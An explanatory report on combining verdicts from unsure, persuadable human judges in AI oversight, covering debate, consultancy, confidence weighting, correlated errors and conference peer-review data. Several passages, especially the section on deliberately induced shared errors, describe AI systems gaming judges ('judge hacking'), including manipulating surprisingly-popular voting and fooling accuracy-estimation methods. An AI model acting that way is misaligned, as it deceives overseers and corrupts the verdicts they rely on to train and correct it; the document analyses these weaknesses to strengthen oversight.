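# Combining the verdicts of unsure and persuadable human judges in AI oversight

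## What human judges do in AI oversight, and why conference reviewing is a useful comparison

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on people's opinions of what an AI system produces. Developers show people, called judges, answers, summaries, computer code or arguments, and ask which is better or whether one is acceptable. They use the replies, called verdicts, to train the system or to decide what it may do. Judges disagree with one another, are often unsure, and often change their minds when they hear a reply to their objections. Whoever runs the procedure therefore has to decide how to combine conflicting verdicts and how much weight to give a judge's stated certainty. A harder problem is telling whether an argument that changed a judge's mind corrected the judge or merely won the judge over, because the two look alike from outside.

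### Why people judge arguments they could not have written

Checking a task is often easier than doing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) arranges tasks by how much a human can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a system can learn these by imitation. Few people could work a simulated robot's joints to produce a backflip, but anyone can see whether the backflip succeeded. Judging is harder when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to notice alone. The judge then needs someone to point out the flaw, and perhaps someone else to explain when a supposed flaw is not real.

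Human judgments become unreliable when the judge knows much less than the AI system. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which would reward lazy and incorrect answers. An AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics would face the same incentive if its reward came from laypeople's evaluations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise.

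Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), give a reason to hope that judges can manage anyway. A capable judge may be able to follow an argument they could never have devised, and test it for consistency and against checkable facts. Irving and Askell also warn that a judge who happily accepts anything that supports an existing bias would reward systems for appealing to that bias. They suggest that hearing arguments improves the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsens those of judges below it, though they present this threshold as an intuition.

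Verdicts reach an AI system by two routes, and the more common one is reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges score or rank a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because human time is too expensive to spend on every output. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Judges' votes can also serve directly as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) polled their judge eight times on each exchange and used the average as the reward. If one side won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and its opponent received 0.25. Their judge was a small language model, but the calculation would be the same for eight people.

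The other route is human approval. In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, expects automated filters to flag suspicious actions by AI systems and a human to confirm any costly response.

A wrong decision about whether to approve an action lets one bad action through or blocks one good one. When a judge's verdicts serve as the reward in training, a consistent mistake does more lasting damage, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. Kenton and colleagues describe the system as learning to exploit its judge's systematic errors. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning verdicts through the judge's weaknesses rather than by being right.

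### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a proposed way to help the judge without requiring the judge to trust either source. In the version that Irving and colleagues introduced, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each system to find whatever will defeat its opponent. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

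Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans toward Bali, but switches to Alaska when the Alaska debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The judge felt able to decide at each stage, but would have chosen wrongly if the debate had ended after the first point about the passport. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. They intend the judge to change their mind along the way, and the whole scheme rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

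In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one of two answers with no opponent. The judge can question it and then accepts or rejects its answer. Suppose the consultant is assigned to argue for Alaska. It mentions the passport, but nobody in the conversation has any reason to bring up the expedited service, so the judge will accept Alaska unless they happen to think of that service themselves.

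Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned both procedures into an experiment. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted verbatim from the story and highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant had twice these limits, to keep the amount of argument per round equal, and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which one person deals with one expert who cannot be trusted. Because the experimenters introduced the dishonesty on purpose, whereas in ordinary RLHF it would be a by-product of training, a consultancy result does not estimate how often a deployed model misleads people.

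### Stated confidence, calibration and discrimination

Most of these procedures also ask judges how sure they are, but on different scales. Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment gave a probability for each answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 100. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks reviewers of its competition proposals for a number from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (absolutely certain).

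Stated confidence can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right, so a calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts given at 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its level. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts and 60 are right. If the judge reports 60% every time, calibration is perfect, but there is no discrimination because the right and wrong verdicts all have the same confidence. If the judge reports 95% on every right verdict and 85% on every wrong one, calibration is very poor because none of the verdicts given at 85% are right. Discrimination is still perfect, and an organiser who discarded every verdict below 90% would keep only the right ones.

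The difference between discrimination and calibration matters when weighting verdicts. AISI lists two ways of using confidence: giving a judge's hesitant choices less weight than their firm ones, or giving poorly calibrated judges less weight than well-calibrated ones. Comparing a judge's own choices requires only discrimination, but adding up confidence across judges also requires that an 80 from one person mean roughly the same as an 80 from another. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal for studying debate judges, would accordingly measure how well they tell true claims from false ones separately from how well their confidence tracks their success. On a five-point scale with verbal labels, discrimination still has meaning, but calibration in the strict sense does not, because nobody has said what share of "4" verdicts ought to be right.

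Organisers can also reward judges for honest numbers. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge at 50% scores −1 before the charge for rounds. One who put 99% on the right answer scores about −0.01, and one who put 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Under this rule a judge gets the best average score by reporting exactly what he or she believes, and bluffing is expensive. The rule makes sincere reports pay, but a sincere judge can still be overconfident.

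### Random error and shared error

If judges make mistakes, the obvious remedy is to ask more of them. Whether it works depends on the kind of mistake. Random error differs from judge to judge: one was tired, another misread a sentence. Shared error pushes many judges the same way, as when most people trust a fluent explanation over a halting one. Suppose each judge's score for an answer equals its true quality, plus an error that all the judges share, plus an error of the judge's own that is unrelated to anybody else's. For the average of n judges, the variance of the error is

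σ²(shared) + σ²(own)/n.

If judges share an error of typical size 1 and each also has an individual error of typical size 2, one judge is typically off by about 2.2, the average of four judges by about 1.4, and the average of a hundred by about 1.02. Adding more judges can't bring this below 1, the size of the shared error.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, a panel can do worse than its individual members. If a trick has a 60% chance of fooling each judge, a single judge resists it 40% of the time, but a large panel voting by majority is fooled almost every time. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) likewise says that juries in debate help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify error when jurors share a bias.

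Training AI debaters makes the errors that human judges share more dangerous than their frequency suggests. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, treats the human judge as a source of noisy answers. Asking the same question enough times removes the noise, but avoiding a systematic mistake requires asking a different question. Even if judges are wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people ordinarily meet, say 1%, debaters trained against them may steer toward those unusual cases, and the judges could then be wrong most of the time.

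### Corrected or merely persuaded

A judge who hears an argument gives, in effect, two verdicts, one before and one after. Four things can happen: the judge can stay right, stay wrong, move from wrong to right, or move from right to wrong. Let a be the share of judges whose first verdict is right. The correction rate, c, is the share of the initially wrong judges who switch to the right answer. The misleading rate, h, is the share of the initially right judges who switch to the wrong one. The judges who are right at the end are those who were right and stayed, a(1 − h), together with those who were wrong and moved, (1 − a)c. So

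accuracy afterwards = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c.

Studies often report only the left-hand side, but very different judges can produce the same value. The table compares a cautious group with an easily persuaded one.

| | Cautious judges | Pliable judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate c | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Misleading rate h | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy afterwards if a = 0.5 | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy afterwards if a = 0.8 | 80% | 68% |

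When half the judges start out right, hearing arguments raises accuracy from 50% to 65% in both the pliable and the cautious group, so the gain alone does not distinguish them. But the arguments mislead 30% of the pliable judges who started out right, compared with 10% of the cautious ones. This difference affects the results on easier cases, where 80% start out right. There, the cautious group's accuracy stays the same and the pliable group's falls by twelve points. In general, hearing arguments raises accuracy only if c/h > a/(1 − a), where a is the share of judges who start out right, c is the share of initially wrong judges the arguments correct, and h is the share of initially right judges they mislead. The more accurate the judges are at the start, the smaller h must be relative to c.

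A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that judges resist persuasion. Training will push a system toward whatever sways judges, and h indicates how much the system could gain by arguing for false answers. Both rates depend on who is arguing and whether anyone replies, so neither is a fixed trait of the judge. A judge who reaches the right answer only because its advocate wrote more still counts toward c. Some people also change their answer just because they are asked again, so a careful study would include a group that answers twice and reads nothing in between.

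Carro and colleagues designed their experiment to detect both when a debate corrected a judge and when it misled one. They asked, for instance, about United States policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. A person who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement that the policy concerned exploratory research, and to reject the true one that it restricted an existing market. Judges chose a statement and stated their confidence before and after reading a debate. About half began with the mistaken general belief, which left comparable room for judges to be corrected or misled.

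In their tests with the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, consultancy lowered overall accuracy from 51.5% to 48%, a statistically insignificant change. This small change combined larger, opposite changes in two groups of judges, which nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges whose instructions included the true general belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those given the false belief.

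### What conference reviewing adds

Experiments of this kind are small. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by human judges. Machine-learning conferences collect tens of thousands of comparable judgments a year through peer review, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 74,000 reviews of over 19,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. The public site shows only final scores, so they saved a copy when the reviews first came out and compared the initial scores with the final ones.

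The procedure has most of the parts of an oversight experiment. Three to five reviewers read each paper, and each gives an overall rating, a confidence score and written criticisms. The authors, who want a favourable verdict, then write a reply, called a rebuttal. Reviewers may revise their ratings before the organisers decide. At another large conference, ICML, the exchange has three rounds, each of at most 5,000 characters: the rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' follow-up. This is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the authors argue for one outcome and the reviewer can question them, but no opponent stands to gain from exposing a weak rebuttal. When a reviewer raises a score afterwards, it is unclear, as in AI oversight, whether the authors cleared up a misunderstanding or were just persuasive.

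Conference records cannot settle which it was, because nobody knows the right answer. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, say that no one observes a paper's true quality, and they define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers have in common. This definition is workable, but it means that their estimates of disagreement capture only random error. A fashion that every reviewer follows would count as quality. Without right answers, we also cannot compute c or h. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that "agreement is not accuracy", and while the records can show how many reviewers moved and in which direction, they cannot show whether those reviewers moved toward the right answer.

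The people involved in conference reviewing also differ from those in AI oversight. Reviewers are specialists, and ICML has them state their areas of expertise and bid for papers, whereas AISI frames its problem around raters who know less than the system they are rating. Paper authors are human, and their writing has not been trained on thousands of earlier verdicts. They can also improve their papers during review. ICLR allows papers for its 2027 meeting to grow from nine pages to ten during the discussion to make room for new results, so a higher score may be the correct response to a better paper.

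Finally, reviewers can see one another's scores when they revise their own, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, often encourage them to reach consensus. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who saw only the rebuttal, and they say they cannot fully separate the effect of colleagues' scores from other causes. Outside pressure can also influence scores. During the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a security flaw to collect and release the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR (2026) then received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores, and it reset every score to its pre-rebuttal value.

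## The theory of combining uncertain votes

The mathematics of combining votes began in 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right if each voter is only somewhat reliable. His jury theorem remains the main reason for asking several judges instead of one. Its assumptions often fail in AI oversight, and much of the later theory deals with such cases.

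### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of n judges picks the right one with probability p. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that each judge does better than chance (p > 1/2) and that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake gives no information about whether another judge made one. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger panel (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

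At p = 0.6, a majority of five judges is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. In a large panel, the share of right votes settles near 60%, which is a majority. When p is below 1/2, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Against the trick that fools 60% of judges, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2% of the time.

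The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another but doesn't ensure that their votes are independent. Their votes still move together if they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. We can restore independence in theory by considering only one kind of case, such as trials in which a witness who seems honest is lying. Once we know about the lie, one juror's error gives us no further information about another's. But jurors are mostly wrong in such trials, which violates the other condition, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

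The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers a weaker version of the theorem, which assumes only that judges meet helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Larger panels are still more accurate than smaller ones, but accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

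### Weights for judges of unequal accuracy

Condorcet gave every judge the same p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should decide when its members want the same thing but differ in ability. If the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known, the best rule gives each vote the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

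the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge is right. The answer with the larger total wins. A judge who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, one at 60% gets 0.41, one at 70% gets 0.85, and one at 90% gets 2.20. A judge who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that a vote from that judge counts for the other answer.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely initially. A judge who is right 90% of the time votes for A nine times as often when A is right as when B is right, so that vote multiplies the odds of A by nine. A vote from a 60% judge multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are independent, their multipliers are multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which each vote's weight is the logarithm of its multiplier. The answer with the larger total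 is the likelier one. Any different rule would sometimes choose the less likely answer, so no rule can be right more often.

Simple majority voting is a special case of weighted voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that it is optimal when all judges are equally accurate, since equal weights have the same effect as no weights. It can also be optimal when accuracies differ somewhat, and *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out exactly when. For example, if three judges are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, the best judge has a weight of 1.39 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.69. No single judge can outvote the other two, so the weighted verdict is always the same as the majority's.

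In a more unequal panel, the weights can overturn the majority. Suppose four judges, each right 60% of the time, vote for A, and a fifth judge, right 90% of the time, votes for B. The four votes for A have a combined weight of 1.62 and the single vote for B has a weight of 2.20, so B wins, and B is 64% likely to be right. But if the organisers have overrated the fifth judge, who is really right only 70% of the time, the correct weight for that vote is 0.85. A is then 68% likely to be right, and the weighted vote has picked the less likely answer.

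At a weight of 2.20, the fifth judge outweighs the other four combined, so the panel's accuracy is that judge's accuracy. The table compares this with an unweighted majority vote and with a rule that caps each judge's assumed accuracy at 80%. The cap lowers the fifth judge's weight to 1.39, so the other four can outvote that judge only if they all vote the other way.

| Rule | Panel accuracy if the fifth judge is right 90% of the time | Panel accuracy if the fifth judge is right 70% of the time |
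|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Full weight (2.20) | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Capped weight (1.39) | 89.0% | 72.1% |

Weighting gains eleven points here if the fifth judge is as good as the organisers think. If that judge is right only 70% of the time, full weighting does slightly worse than a simple majority vote. The two rules are equally accurate when the fifth judge is right about 73% of the time. Compared with full weighting, the cap loses one point if the organisers' rating is correct and gains two if the judge is at 70%, so it is attractive whenever organisers have real doubts about a judge's rating.

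### Overstated confidence and cautious weights

The easiest way to estimate p is from the judge's own stated confidence. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a method that does this, so a judge's weight can change from one case to the next. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* uses a version that converts each stated confidence c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), adds these up across the group, and multiplies the total by a constant. The method can make good use of a judge who knows some subjects well and others badly. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3% after an AI debate.

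The logarithm gives extreme claims great influence. A judge who reports 99% outweighs eleven judges who report 60%, and a judge who reports 100% gets infinite weight. Overconfidence doesn't change the verdict if it multiplies every judge's log-odds by the same number, because their relative weights stay the same. It does harm when some judges overstate their confidence more than others, because they take influence from colleagues who report honestly.

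Besides capping the weights, organisers can shrink them, which means pulling each judge's weight toward that of a typical judge, and pulling harder when they know little about the judge. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a rule for doing so from a judge's record. If the judge was right on k of m known-answer cases, the weight is

log((α + k)/(β + m − k)),

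where α and β work like a starting record of α right answers and β wrong ones. Setting both to 1 assumes that a judge could have any accuracy from 0 to 100% with equal probability. A judge who got five out of five right would get infinite weight from the raw record but 1.79 from the shrunken one. A judge who got nine out of ten right drops from 2.20 to 1.61. In the five-judge panel this is just below the 1.62 of the four 60% judges, so shrinking alone would reverse the verdict. Organisers who know from experience that their judges are usually right about 60% of the time could start everyone with six right answers and four wrong ones, and the same judge would then get 1.10.

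Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five judges to see how long a record has to be before raw log-odds weights become safe. They compared these weights with a cautious one, the judge's observed accuracy minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5. When they chose the judges' accuracies to make cautious weighting perform as badly as possible, the raw weights did better after about 13 known-answer cases per judge. When they drew the accuracies at random, this took about 60 cases, and the shrunken weights beat both alternatives throughout. The random test slightly favored the shrunken weights, because their starting record matched the way the accuracies were drawn.

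Cautious weights also seem to lose little accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, for judges whose accuracy is known exactly, the loss is never more than 1/16, or about six percentage points. Few oversight projects will have 60 known-answer cases for every judge, so cautious or shrunken weights are the sensible default.

### The effective number of judges

Every weight so far assumes independent errors. To see what happens without independence, let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the judges are equally noisy, the average of n of their scores is as precise as the average of

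n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. This is the earlier formula for shared and individual error in another form, with r as the shared part of each judge's error variance. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. At r = 0.3, seven judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 3.3.

| Judges on the panel | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
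|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low". The best recent measurements come from panels of language models, which are easier to question thousands of times than people are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, with the first five contributing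 almost all of that.

Correlated errors make agreement less reassuring. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points because its errors overlapped heavily with those of two other models. Larger panels hardly help. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same kinds of question and found 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

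Human panels appear to be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human labels carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate is rough because it comes from sampling the pooled labels as if all annotators were interchangeable. The annotators were also reading pairs of short sentences, with nobody trying to persuade them.

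The formula is exact for the average of equally noisy, equally correlated scores, but only a guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. The result also depends on what the panel is for. When Li and colleagues measured how closely their 32 models reproduced the spread of opinion among people, instead of how often they matched one correct label, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 human judges.

Choosing judges who make different errors can help a panel more than adding similar judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six, with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised the panels' effective size, a measure of how varied the judges' errors were, by 25% to 56%, and slightly improved their accuracy. An organiser who hires only the top scorers on a qualifying test may therefore end up with judges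 who tend to make the same mistakes.

### Judges who read the same text

In debate and consultancy, all the judges of a case usually read the same transcript. Dietrich and List (2004) studied the courtroom version of this arrangement in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, so that even a perfect reader of the evidence would convict. In their model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the shared evidence. A larger jury averages out individual misreadings but cannot correct misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

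Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, and each judge reads it correctly 70% of the time. One judge is right 62% of the time, a majority of five is right 70% of the time, and even a very large panel is right only 80% of the time. If the judges instead read the evidence correctly 95% of the time, a single judge is right 77% of the time, and extra judges can add at most three points. The correlation between two judges' errors also rises from 0.11 to 0.73, because careful judges err mostly on the same cases, those where the evidence is misleading. A high correlation between judges' errors therefore doesn't show that the judges are poor.

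The same limit applies to unanimous verdicts. If both answers were equally likely at the start, a unanimous verdict in this example justifies at most 80% confidence. Dietrich and List point out that ten million jurors could all vote "guilty" without establishing guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

A persuasive text can lead judges into the same error in two ways. It can omit something important, which would mislead even an ideal reader. The consultant arguing for Alaska does this by never mentioning the expedited passport. Or it can contain everything a judge needs but present it so that most people misread it. This violates Dietrich and List's assumption that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, and adding readers then makes the majority verdict less reliable. Asking judges to work alone prevents neither problem, because their errors are correlated through the text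 they all read, not through conversation.

### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Organisers often have too few cases with known answers, or none at all. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement alone. Their example was a group of anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a provisional answer to each case, such as the majority's. It then calculates how often each judge differs from the provisional answers and in which direction, gives more accurate judges more weight, and recalculates the answers. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilise.

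A case with three judges shows why agreement contains information about accuracy. If two judges err independently and have accuracies p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability a, where

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Suppose Ann agrees with Ben and with Cara on 66% of cases each, while Ben and Cara agree on 58%. We can solve the three equations for the judges' accuracies without knowing the right answer to any case. In the only solution where the judges beat chance, Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cara are each right 70% of the time.

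The calculation assumes that judges err independently, and when their errors are correlated, it can do worse than a majority vote. On Kohli's main set of items, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a majority vote. Kohli attributes the loss to correlated errors, which can distort the estimates of each judge's accuracy. The method beat the majority by 0.8 points on another set and made almost no difference on two more. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, as measured against the right answers, hardly helped either.

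In *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) address the case where most people are wrong. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most others to say yes.

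Suppose 65% vote yes. Yes-voters predict that 80% will vote yes, and no-voters predict 70%. The average prediction is then 76.5%. Since "yes" got fewer votes than predicted, the method picks "no", even though only 35% voted for it. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks and dermatologists' diagnoses, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. The method relies on an informed minority who know both the right answer and the mistake that others are likely to make.

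### Why the most confident judge is often right, and when this fails

People who decide together already use a kind of confidence weighting. In *Optimally Interacting Minds*, Bahrami, Olsen, Latham and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people watch two brief displays and say which contained a slightly stronger pattern. When the two disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than their better member did alone, but pairs with very unequal eyesight did worse. Partners who could not talk gained nothing from being in a pair, even when they learned the right answers afterwards.

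Bahrami and colleagues could explain these results by assuming that partners share how sure they feel and go with the stronger feeling. If s₁ and s₂ measure how well each person tells the displays apart, the pair achieves

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Two equally sensitive partners gain about 41% in sensitivity by working together. The pair beats its better member only if the weaker partner is at least 41% as sensitive as the stronger one. With more unequal partners, the pair does worse than its better member because "fairly sure" counts the same from both people, although it is weaker evidence from the less sensitive one. Pooling confidence across judges whose scales differ can therefore fail even when nobody is bluffing.

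Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found that the benefit did not require a conversation. He paired the answers of people who had worked alone and took the more confident answer to each question. This was more accurate than the better member of the pair on perceptual questions that most people got right, but it reduced accuracy on questions that most people got wrong. In *When Two Heads Are Better than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015), Koriat found the same reversal in pairs who discussed their answers.

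His explanation is that people answer by bringing a few considerations to mind, and feel confident when these all point the same way. Since people draw on mostly the same considerations, the common answer also tends to be the confident one, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of the available considerations on a question favour the wrong answer, and each judge thinks of five at random and goes with the majority of them. About 84% of judges will answer wrongly. All five considerations agree for 20% of the judges who are wrong but only 1.5% of those who are right. An organiser who kept only the verdicts of judges whose five considerations agreed would lower accuracy from 16% to about 1%.

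Koriat's results still allow confidence to be useful. On questions that most judges get right, which may be the large majority, the same mechanism makes confident verdicts more accurate. But an organiser cannot tell from the judges' confidence alone whether most of them have got a particular question right.

### Shared errors induced on purpose

An AI system trained to win verdicts may find arguments that lead judges to make the same new errors, and every method of combining votes is vulnerable to such errors in a different way.

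When the majority decides, a slightly more persuasive argument is much more likely to win if its chance of fooling each judge is near 50%. An argument with a 55% chance of fooling each judge independently has about an 84% chance of fooling a majority of 101 judges.

Weights based on a judge's record on known-answer cases fail when a system uses a misleading argument that those cases did not include. A judge who is right on 90% of ordinary cases gets a weight of 2.20. If a new kind of argument fools this judge 80% of the time, the correct weight on cases that use it is −1.39, so the vote should count for the other side. Capping or shrinking the weights limits what a system can gain by winning over one influential judge, but does not protect against an argument that fools most of the panel.

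An AI system can manipulate stated confidence more directly. In Koriat's account, a judge's confidence depends on how consistently the available considerations favor one verdict, and in AI oversight the AI system supplies many of those considerations. A one-sided text can therefore make a judge both wrong and confident. The log-odds formula has no separate term for whether a judge changed sides after reading the text, so it treats confidence produced by the text like any other confidence.

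The Dawid–Skene method can give the most weight to judges who fall for the same trick. In the earlier example, Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara are each right 70% of the time. Suppose a trick now makes Ben and Cara fail on mostly the same cases, so that they agree on 90% of cases instead of 58%. Their accuracy has not changed, and each still agrees with Ann 66% of the time. But the same three equations now put Ben and Cara's accuracy at 95% and Ann's at 68%, so the best judge gets the least weight. The more reliably the trick works, the more convincing these estimates look.

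Surprisingly popular voting works better as long as some judges see through the argument and realise that others will not. If nobody notices the trick, the predictions cannot reveal it. A system that learns how the organisers count votes could also manipulate the predictions directly, for example by arguing for a false answer and adding that most people mistakenly choose the other one. Judges who believe this will vote for the false answer but predict that few others will, which will make the false answer surprisingly popular.

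## Conference records on disagreement and stated confidence

The benefit of adding a judge to a panel, or of giving confident judges more weight, depends on how noisy individual verdicts are and whether more confident verdicts are less noisy. Conference reviews provide evidence on both.

### The same papers before two committees

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS tested how much a decision depends on who makes it. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees review each one, with at least three reviewers per committee. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. The organisers assigned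 each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split the chairs and reviewers at random into two committees without telling them that the paper had a second copy.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Different decisions expected from random acceptance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
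| Acceptances that the other committee matched | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Rejections that the other committee would have reversed | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a fresh set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The apparent improvement between 2014 and 2021 is probably not real. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that for 118 of the 882 papers, the authors withdrew both copies after seeing the reviews, so the committees could not disagree on them. The committees differed on 26.6% of the other 764.

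Many of the differences were close calls. Area chairs had marked some decisions as ones they would not mind changing, and if these are not counted as disagreements, the 2021 rate falls to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the answers the area chair called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements were more serious. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a close precedent that the other had missed, and on 24 papers the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Unanimity in a small panel that has discussed a case is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

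Agreement was much lower on rare judgments. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or special mention. Among the duplicated papers, one set of committees selected 29 and the other selected 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this selection may be more subjective than scoring, since committees also consider how widely a paper will appeal. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, again with three in common, so a second committee repeated only about 13% of the flags. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what deserved a flag. An AI developer that asks people to flag worrying behaviour could face the same problem, and the lack of a flag from a single reader would then be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

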